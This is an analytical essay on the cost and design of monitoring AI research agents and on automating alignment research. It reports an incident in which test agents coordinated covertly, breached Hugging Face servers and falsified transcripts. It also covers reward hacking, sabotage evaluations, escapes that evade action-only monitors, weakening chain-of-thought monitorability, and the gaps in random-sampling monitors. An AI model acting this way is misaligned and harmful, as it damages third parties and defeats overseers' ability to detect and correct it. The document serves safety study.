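A hypothetical lab has 100 units of compute for research and development. It uses 35 for training runs, including experimental ones, 55 for running agents and 10 for safety research, and it doesn't yet monitor its agents. At OpenAI's overhead of 20 percent, monitoring all of them would take 11 units.

If the lab takes those 11 units from training, its compute for capabilities falls from 90 units to 79. If the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of this compute, the lab would progress at √(79/90) ≈ 0.94 times its earlier pace, a slowdown of about 6 percent. Progress that used to take a year would take about 25 days longer. A lab that had doubled its pace, as METR estimates Anthropic has, would still progress about 1.9 times as fast as it did before the doubling.

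The square root is only a convenient assumption, so the next table shows how the slowdown changes with both the overhead and the exponent relating progress to compute.

| Monitoring overhead | Units of compute | Slowdown, cube root | Slowdown, square root | Slowdown, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.75 | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 10% | 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| 20% | 11 | 4% | 6% | 12% |
| 40% | 22 | 9% | 13% | 24% |

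How much monitoring slows progress also depends on what the lab gives up for it. Taking all 11 units from training cuts training compute by almost a third and leaves every agent running. If progress is proportional to the fourth root of training compute and to the fourth root of agent compute, the slowdown is 9 percent. Under the same assumption, a lab that reduced its agents instead would slow by only 4.5 percent. It would use 45.8 units to run agents and 9.2 to monitor them, within the original 55. The slowdown is smaller because each unit of agents the lab gives up also frees a fifth of a unit of monitoring.

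Taking the compute for monitoring from the safety budget would be the worst choice for safety research. Monitoring needs 11 units, so it would use up all 10 units in that budget and still leave the lab one unit short.

Eleven units may also be too low for this lab. OpenAI also monitors a model's attempts during reinforcement learning when they involve tools. If such attempts took 20 of the lab's 35 training units, monitoring them would use another 4 units, and the slowdown under the square-root assumption would be about 9 percent. Agents that do safety research also need monitoring.

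Monitoring needs more compute as automation advances. If agents came to use 75 units and training only 15, full monitoring of the agents would take 15 units, as much as all of training. The lab could hardly take that compute from training, so it would have to run fewer agents or reduce the compute that monitoring needs.

The example so far leaves out the time monitoring can save. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. A 6 percent slowdown amounts to a little over three weeks a year, so monitoring that prevented two complete two-week stoppages in a year would save more time than it took. OpenAI's pause, however, delayed its work less than a complete stoppage would have, because other research continued. Monitoring can also lead to pauses. In September, OpenAI's monitors caught a model reaching the internet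 from an environment that should have been isolated, and the company again paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened containment. Without the alert, it might not have known about the weakness.

### Making monitoring cheaper

A lab can save compute by checking everything cheaply and examining only part of it closely. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four layers:

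- **Activation probes** are small programs that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity.
- A **model-based reviewer** reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
- An **investigative agent** reconstructs what happened and can run code to check the evidence.
- An **automated investigation** of sensitive work compares the agent's transcript with network records and other data before deciding whether to alert a person.

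The first layer uses little compute, and each later one uses more compute on fewer cases. OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much misbehavior as possible, even if this causes more false alarms. It also sends the reviewer a random 5 percent of the activity the probes don't flag, because it is still testing whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior.

Suppose the reviewer would use 20 percent as much compute as the agents if it read everything, while probes use 0.5 percent and flag a tenth of all activity. The reviewer would read that tenth plus 5 percent of the rest, or 14.5 percent of the total. The overhead would be 0.5 + 0.145 × 20 = 3.4 percent, not counting any deeper investigations. In the 100-unit budget, monitoring would take about 2 units instead of 11, and the slowdown would be about 1 percent.

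OpenAI can't expect to cut its reported 20 percent by this much, because its monitoring was already staged when it made that estimate. Its frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic also skip the first layer of probes and go straight to the reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. OpenAI is moving toward checking this work at least every 30 minutes. More frequent checks can catch a problem sooner, but they use more compute if the reviewer has to reread earlier material each time.

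Random sampling is much better at finding repeated behavior than at stopping single acts. If the probes miss one dangerous action, a 5 percent sample has a 5 percent chance of including it. If an agent repeats the action on 14 separate occasions, the sample has about a 51 percent chance of including at least one of them, and after 59 occasions the chance is 95 percent. The reviewer would still have to recognize the problem. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to learn whether agents cut corners in their tests, but a poor way to protect model weights that an agent could copy in one attempt.

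A lab could also save compute by having monitors read only agents' actions and skip their chain of thought. The saving may not be worth it, since *Monitoring monitorability* found that monitors work better in practical settings when they can read the chain of thought.

Before choosing an oversight system that uses less compute, a lab can test how much it would miss. Chan and colleagues suggest experiments in which a model is instructed to sabotage research and the lab measures how often its oversight system detects the attempt. If a system with a 4 percent compute overhead detected nearly as many attempts as one with a 20 percent overhead, the lab could use the difference for safety research.

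### How much to spend on safety research

How much compute monitoring needs depends on how many agents are running and how dangerous their work is. There is no comparable way to determine the right amount for safety research. The usual economic test is whether the last unit of compute would do more good elsewhere.

In the original budget, moving one unit of compute from capabilities to safety research would cut capabilities compute by about 1 percent and raise safety compute by 10 percent. If the output of both follows the square root of compute, capabilities progress would slow by about 0.6 percent and safety research would increase by about 5 percent. The move is worth making unless the lab values a 1 percent gain in capabilities more than about nine times as much as a 1 percent gain in safety research, a ratio few labs would defend in public.

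But compute may help safety research less than it helps capabilities. If safety output followed the fourth root of compute, the extra unit would add only 2.4 percent, and a lab that valued capabilities about four times as much as safety could refuse the move. A lab may therefore have a small safety budget because it gives safety low priority, or because its safety researchers can't make good use of more chips.

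Ideas seem to be scarce. Pachocki writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models generalize from their training to new situations, and are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Extra chips don't help much if nobody knows which experiment to run. OpenAI also enlarged its safety effort by adding people, which suggests it was short of people too.

Other safety work clearly needs compute. To find out whether an alignment method still works on a frontier model, a lab has to train or at least test a model of that size. A safety team given only old or small models would learn little about the systems the lab was most worried about. Pachocki considers validating alignment techniques on frontier models arguably more important at present than the techniques themselves. He also wants to scale up the training of monitors that have direct access to a model's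 internal activity. OpenAI now applies its core alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning.

Safety teams can now use compute to run AI agents that do some of the work they lack staff for, as long as people can check the results. This makes it harder to decide how to divide compute.

A lab can easily check whether its safety teams are short of compute. It can record how long approved safety experiments wait for chips and how much of their allocation safety teams leave unused. It can also ask the teams what they would give up for more compute. If safety researchers would give up many colleagues for a little more, they are short of compute. OpenAI's survey on what researchers would give up to keep coding agents covered the research organization as a whole. Chan and colleagues recommend comparing productivity gains between safety teams and others, which would show whether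 safety research is falling behind as agents improve.

Some projects improve both safety and capabilities, so they slow progress less than they seem to. Pachocki's examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training. It was an advance in alignment and was also key to making early AI assistants useful. Work against *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers intended, also improves both, because a coding agent that fakes its test results is less safe and less useful.

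A lab will often fund such projects for commercial reasons, so a safety budget does the most good where the lab has little other reason to spend. Tests for hidden goals, for example, may not improve any product, and bad results could delay one. But safety teams that look only for this kind of work could lose touch with the methods labs use to train models.

### Whether to require a minimum share

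In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A minimum share of compute for safety would be a narrower version of this idea, which a lab could adopt voluntarily or a government could require.

The main reason to set a minimum is that safety compute is easy to take away. Researchers can always find another use for chips, as OpenAI noticed when it restricted work on Astra. A rival's new model is also a more visible problem than a safety experiment that never ran. A minimum would make it harder for executives to take compute from safety teams before every launch. It would also let those teams plan long projects and hire people to run them.

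A common minimum would also reduce the penalty for being careful. A lab that moves 10 units of compute from capabilities to safety on its own loses ground to its competitors. If all labs do it, they keep roughly the same order, provided that foreign labs follow the rule too or are too far behind to benefit.

The strongest objection is that a lab could relabel its compute. Suppose the lab in the example monitors all its agents and also uses 8 of its 79 capabilities units to prevent reward hacking in coding. It could report that safety receives 10 percent of its compute if it counted only safety research, 21 percent if it included monitoring, or 29 percent if it also included the work on reward hacking. Each definition is reasonable, and a legal minimum would give the lab a reason to switch from the narrowest to the broadest without changing how it uses its compute.

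A minimum that counts research and monitoring together would also have perverse effects. With a minimum of 20 percent, the lab could cut safety research from 10 units to 9, because monitoring supplies the other 11. If agents grew to 75 units and monitoring to 15, research could fall to 5. If the lab found a way to monitor just as well for 2 units, its safety share would drop from 21 percent to 12, so the efficiency gain would put it in violation of the rule.

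Nobody has a good basis for choosing the minimum share, either. The right share depends on how dangerous a lab's models are and on whether its safety work is short of compute, and both change quickly. Labs would run unnecessary experiments to meet a minimum that was too high, while executives could treat a low one as all the compute they had to provide.

Separate rules for monitoring and research would avoid several of these problems. A monitoring rule could specify which agents a lab has to watch and how quickly it must respond to an alert, as OpenAI's internal requirements do. The lab could then meet the standard as cheaply as possible, and an auditor could check records of which agents ran without a monitor.

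A compute minimum makes more sense for safety research, where the benefits are distant and nothing comparable forces a lab to invest. The minimum would need a narrow definition of safety research that excludes monitoring, ordinary security and work the lab would do anyway to improve its products. Deciding what a lab would do anyway takes judgment, so an auditor would have to look at individual projects as well as the totals. Labs could first report their compute use under common definitions for a year or two, so that any minimum is based on what they actually use.

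Fist and colleagues make a more flexible proposal, which is to reward labs for moving resources out of the riskiest research once automation passes a threshold. A lab whose models pose little danger would remain free to allocate its compute as it chose, while one that had doubled its pace would have a reason to shift compute toward making further automation safer. But the government would still have to decide which projects count as safer, so labs would still have an incentive to relabel their work.

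## Overseeing research that AI does

Compute for monitoring does little good if nobody understands the alerts or has the authority to act on them. Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing what agents produce. The *oversight gap* is the difference between the oversight the research needs and what it gets. A lab with enough staff and tools to close the gap can still leave it open, because oversight takes time that could go to research.

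### What widens the gap and what narrows it

Agents produce more than people can read. Suppose an engineer used to spend one hour of an eight-hour day reviewing code, four writing it and three on other work. If the amount of code rose eightfold, as it has at Anthropic, reviewing it all with the same care would take the whole day. If agents did all the writing, the engineer would have five hours for review, enough for about 60 percent of the code, but might prefer to spend the four freed hours on new projects. Human code review has been a bottleneck at Anthropic.

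People who stop doing the work also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. One Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". If a lab cuts its research staff, fewer people can review the work or object to a bad decision. Each decision matters more too, because the next model they approve may be a much larger jump in capability.

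Other effects of automation narrow the gap. Agents leave fuller records than human researchers do, including every command they run and much of their reasoning. A lab can watch them continuously, which human employees would not accept, and can use other AI systems to read the records. Agents may also eventually make fewer errors than people. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI failed to see what its agents were doing despite having extensive records and several alerts.

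### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The July incident began while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, in an environment designed to isolate them from the internet and from each other. The agents that drove the incident ran mostly on an unreleased research model trained to be very persistent. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were impossible by mistake. OpenAI's technical report found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among these 198.

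Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for each other in a shared software service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the tasks, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

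OpenAI had several chances to notice:

| Date | What OpenAI learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents kept using the service |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to the hacking test and its message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
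| July 5 | The service had failed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led investigators to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI linked the two cases, told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

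By the time OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, as The Decoder reports.

The security tools raised alerts two weeks before the attack, so they worked at least in part. But the staff who received the alerts attributed them to a problem with one test and one piece of software. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the communication between agents was. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but an alert would have helped only if the team had responded differently than it did on June 27.

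The investigation afterward also showed how hard it is to oversee so many agents. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. A lab that relies on such records has to store them where agents can't alter them.

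Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents took sustained action against real people in one of its tests.

### Four layers of oversight

A lab can review agents' work, monitor their behavior, limit their access and require human approval for large decisions. Each of these measures can catch some problems that the others miss.

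*Review* of code is the easiest to automate. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they enter the codebase. The company studied past incidents on claude.ai and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. That is useful, because these bugs had got past very good engineers, but the other two-thirds would still have reached users. The engineers had written the code themselves, so the test doesn't show how well Claude finds mistakes in code that another copy of Claude wrote.

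Research results are harder to review than code, because a wrong conclusion doesn't crash anything. A reviewer may have to repeat the experiment. People can do this for only a small sample of agents' results, so it makes sense to choose those that would change the next model or justify a large training run.

*Monitors* watch what agents do as well as what they produce, but they can share the weaknesses of the models they watch. In an AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19 percent of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). If a second monitor also missed 19 percent, and its failures were unrelated to the first one's, only about 4 percent (0.19 × 0.19) would get past both. If both missed the same records, 19 percent would still get through. A second monitor therefore helps more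 if it comes from a different model family.

*Limits on access* work even when the monitors miss something. Before the incident, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach the internet indirectly through a service they needed for installing software. OpenAI now puts two independent network barriers around high-risk work, so that one failure should not let an agent through. AISI has tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests.

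Clear instructions help too. AISI found that Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others use, in 29.2 percent of test runs. The attacks became much rarer when researchers told the model that everything not listed was out of bounds, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its products made models over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test. This improvement is easy to make, but it depends on the model's obedience, so a lab still needs the barriers.

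*Human approval* is the last layer, and it depends on the information people have when they decide. On June 27, a person considered whether to stop the test and made the wrong choice. OpenAI has since changed the default for its most serious alerts, and now expects the teams on call to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. A lab could apply the same rule to training runs by not starting one while a serious question about the previous model remains open.

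### Mistakes, cheating and sabotage

An agent's work can be wrong because the agent made an honest mistake, cheated to get a good score (*reward hacking*), or deliberately damaged the research (*sabotage*). The evidence is strong for the first two and weak for sabotage.

AI agents routinely make honest mistakes. OpenAI's agents still fail at most of their longer tasks, and the agents in the shadow evaluation drew confident conclusions from poor tests. Such errors don't depend on who is checking, so random sampling and a second reviewer can find many of them.

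Reward hacking is also common. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each, and all five cheated. More capable models did not cheat more, which suggests that training matters more than ability. When AISI asked the models about it afterward, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time.

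OpenAI found that its own training had encouraged this behavior. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, but it obtained the original, submitted an exact copy and received a reward. This kind of cheating became more frequent over the training runs behind the models in the Hugging Face incident. AISI warns that it is especially dangerous in safety research, where people can't easily verify success. To catch such cheating, a lab can keep some tests hidden from the agents and investigate any score that seems too good.

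*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested four frontier models for sabotage by having them work as coding assistants on safety research in a simulated lab. It found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to do the work. In later AISI tests, however, Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6 did, and its outputs were more likely to misrepresent its reasoning. The newer Opus 4.7 did not seem to do either.

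These tests cover few scenarios, and models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Exame reports an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected a test in 57 to 84 percent of attempts at one test, but in only 5 to 24 percent of the real coding sessions examined. The absence of confirmed sabotage is therefore only mildly reassuring. A saboteur would also choose the places with the weakest checks, so a lab can't rely on random samples and must depend more on limiting access.

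The Hugging Face incident most closely resembled reward hacking. The agents knew the attack was outside their task and tried to hide their cheating from the automated scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. However, METR reports that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which fits reward hacking less well because they were not just pursuing their own scores.

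### How a fault reaches the next model

Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, and become more frequent and harder to understand. A fault can pass from one model to the next in several ways, and each calls for a different check:

| Route | How the fault passes | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The old model writes or grades examples, and the new model learns its habits | Tests of the old model before it becomes a teacher, and filters on the data it produces |
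| Code | The old model introduces a bug or weakens a safeguard in the training software | Review by people and by a different model, and a small training run that compares old and new code |
| Evaluations | The old model writes or scores the tests, which then miss faults that it shares | Tests that people wrote, and deliberately planted faults that the tests should find |
| Shared systems | Agents leave files or accounts that later agents find | A rebuild from clean copies |

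The incident involved two of these routes. The agents that set up the new message board on July 8 ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while an earlier board and unauthorized internet access were available. Its training had sometimes rewarded agents for collaborating through improvised channels. OpenAI had repaired the software by then, but the model had already learned the behavior. On July 19, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in a shared storage area and used it to regain administrator access.

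These examples show that faults can spread, but not that they grow with each generation, as Anthropic fears. They also show why a lab needs a record of which models helped to train which others. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives on July 25, which required knowing what the derivatives were. The company has also promised to filter AI-written training data more strictly and to test the alignment of models that it uses only internally or as teachers.

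### What the chain of thought still reveals

Many of these checks are easier if a monitor can read an agent's reasoning. After the incident, OpenAI searched the written reasoning from millions of past attempts to learn when the cheating had begun, and found that it described the models' attempts to deceive the scorer very openly. Newer models may leave less of this evidence, and tests support two of the reasons Pachocki gives for this.

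Models have gained more control over their written reasoning. An OpenAI-led study from March 2026 asked 13 models to change their reasoning in specified ways, such as avoiding certain words. The models succeeded in 0.1 to 15.4 percent of cases, according to Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60.9 percent of cases with reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card described a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use its reasoning, The Stack reports. A model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily hide anything, but reasoning that looks harmless becomes weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

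Models also need less written reasoning to solve hard problems. When AISI tested models on mathematics without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2026) found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. OpenAI's pretraining has improved much faster this year, so the chain of thought may also lose its value for monitoring faster.

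Monitors that read only actions are not a full replacement. AISI tested such a monitor by telling models to escape from simulated test environments. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The 45 percent is therefore a poor estimate of the risk in a real lab, but the rise from earlier models is a bad sign. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

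Written reasoning can mislead a monitor. In the simulation where GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 percent of violations, it missed 51 percent when it could also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain why or give the number of records, so the result may be specific to that test. *Monitoring monitorability* found that reading the chain of thought helped monitors in practical settings. Both results make sense if reasoning helps a monitor when it reveals a violation but misleads it when it contains a plausible excuse.

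Monitoring a model's chain of thought may fail even on tasks so hard that the model has to write out its work. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes the steps a model takes from its reason for giving an answer. A model might have to write down every step of a calculation and still leave out why it chose a misleading method.

Labs can slow the decline in how well they can monitor models' written reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several causes, including training that penalizes what a monitor finds in the reasoning, and accidents that let the reasoning influence a model's score. Both can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. A lab can avoid training against its monitor and can check its training runs for such accidents, but it has less control over what models learn to do without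 writing out their reasoning.

Researchers are looking for replacements for chain-of-thought monitoring. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) examined five sources of information about a model: its behavior, its chain of thought, its internal activity, its memory, and training that makes it more honest. OpenAI's activation probes already use internal activity, but they have not yet been shown to work against unfamiliar misbehavior. Honesty training would be valuable if models reliably reported their own violations, but in AISI's cheating study they did so less than half the time. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, wrote when Astra came out that monitoring the chain of thought had "no good substitute now".

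Until there is one, a lab can make up for weaker monitoring by giving agents fewer opportunities to do harm. If the share of escape attempts that go unnoticed triples, the lab must cut attempts by two-thirds to keep the expected number of unnoticed attempts the same. It could do this by running fewer agents with access to sensitive systems, fixing impossible tasks before agents get stuck on them, or reserving the most sensitive work for a less capable model whose reasoning is easier to read.

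## Handing safety research to AI

Labs need replacements for weakening safety methods, such as chain-of-thought monitoring, and hope AI agents will help find them. If agents can speed up capabilities research, they might speed up safety research as much. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls it a "recipe for disaster" if agents accelerate capabilities research while safety research still depends on people, who are few and slow.

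According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), OpenAI built its superalignment team around a plan to create a trustworthy AI alignment researcher about as good as a human one and then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike now works at Anthropic and still favors this approach. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that people only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well, so they don't have to align a superintelligence themselves.

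The main worry is that safety results are harder to check than capability results. Researchers can test whether a model has become better at coding. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lab can't safely find out whether a very capable model would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance. Safety researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then judge what the results imply.

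### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic's first large test of automated alignment researchers, in April 2026, used *weak-to-strong supervision*, a problem with a clear score. The task is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, many of which are wrong. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI smarter than they are.

The score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

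PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the one the strong model gets when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the best possible score is 80 percent. A student that learns from the teacher and reaches 65 percent has recovered 5 of the 20 points between those scores, so its PGR is 0.25. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

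In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task where models predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The two researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. In the example above, the student would score 64.6 percent at the first PGR and 79.4 percent at the second. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

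Each agent proposed its own ideas, ran experiments and shared its findings on a forum. A remote server held the correct answers and returned only scores. One of the simple methods that resulted had a PGR of 0.68. It trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, and then on all of them.

The researchers also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered much less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the people had. The researchers also chose the problem, built the tests and looked for cheating, so Clark understates their part in *Import AI 454* when he calls setting these directions the only meaningful role that people played in the research.

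The comparison with people favored the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week together put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they only tuned existing methods. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them pick methods that happened to suit the test.

Trials on other tasks are therefore better evidence. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics but only 0.47 in coding, which was still about double the human result there. Their second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but worsened coding performance.

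The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues give its PGR as 0.78, so the best method may not have had a production trial. A single attempt with a simple scoring technique can't show that the agents' ideas fail on real models, but the result fits the team's broader observation that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

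The agents also tried to game the score. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. In coding, where the student had to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead. Agents also changed their answer to one test question at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer.

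None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. It could do so partly because the tasks had known answers and a clear rule that the student should learn from the teacher. If a research task had neither, researchers could mistake a trick for a real result.

### Ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on a wider range of safety problems. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of misbehavior in small, publicly available models. These included deception, reward hacking, jailbreaks (in which a user tricks a model into helping with something harmful) and sycophancy (in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief).

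Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. They then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring.

For each of three to five benchmarks, the program measured the fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions. For example, a method that closed 40 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 percent on another would score √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2. If it made no progress on the second, it would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

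Each failure also had a hidden benchmark that the agents did not know about and could not access. The top-ranked method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always held in conversations where another AI invented new situations to provoke the misbehavior.

For a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. They proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150.

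Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose all methods were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 150 would then look about 8 points better than it was, compared with about 3 points for the best of four, which is roughly the number of human ideas per failure. The top-ranked methods' results on the hidden benchmarks are stronger evidence, because the ranking did not depend on those benchmarks. However, the researchers used those results to choose which of the leading methods to try on larger models and in the invented conversations.

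The fixes had side effects. The study rejected methods that clearly harmed a model's general abilities, but its check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that the models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The later version drops "reliably" from the title and says the methods "largely" preserve capabilities.

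The study's monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. In eight, it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. None of the ten reported methods was flagged, but the monitor used the same model as the agents and may have shared their blind spots.

The last experiment was closest to what a lab would do. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best reached 65 percent on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72 percent. This result is more encouraging than the production trial in April. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing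 for the same audit that measured its success.

### Which safety problems have a score

Both studies used problems that people had already turned into numbers. Much safety research is harder to score:

| Kind of work | Example | How a lab can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Known failures | Sycophancy, jailbreaks | Hidden benchmarks and trials on larger models |
| Attack and defense | Whether a monitor catches sabotage | Count how many planned attacks get through |
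| Experiments that need interpretation | What a pattern in a model's internal activity means | Repeat the experiment and test new predictions |
| Rare or slow failures | Misbehavior that appears only after days of work | Long, expensive runs that may still miss it |
| Judgments with no timely test | Whether the evidence shows that the next model is safe | Careful thought and argument |

Carlsmith expects AI to do well at the first three kinds, since people have a good record of judging experimental science. He is most worried about what he calls conceptual research, where people can judge an answer only by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophers and forecasters judge answers the same way, and they often fail to agree.

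Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, counts making a particular model more aligned, for example by producing its training data, as a further kind of work. The Opus 4.8 experiment was work of this kind. Cotton-Barratt thinks labs should track it separately from research, because subtle misalignment in the agents could do a different amount of damage. A mistake in a research paper misleads its readers, while an agent that makes a mistake in training data can change the next model directly.

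Researchers can make some problems easier to score. *Alignment is not solved* gives several examples, including PGR for weak-to-strong supervision and automated audits for finished models. Agents can help too. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), an agent builds a complete benchmark, sometimes from a single sentence about what to measure, and an AI judge reviews whether it is valid. But if an agent's benchmark has a hidden flaw, every method that agents later optimize against it inherits the flaw.

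Agents may also speed up the easy parts of safety research while the hard parts fall behind. The August agents could try about 150 methods per failure because each method took half an hour to train. If a failure appears only after a week of work, the agents have to wait a week for each result.

### When human judgment is the only check

Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue that automated safety research could produce a convincing case that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

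Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly. Agents that learn from human approval on such tasks learn to avoid the mistakes people notice, so the remaining mistakes are the ones people miss. Some of these may also be unlike human mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. In most sciences, later results would expose such errors, but in alignment, a lab might deploy a misaligned model before it discovered the error.

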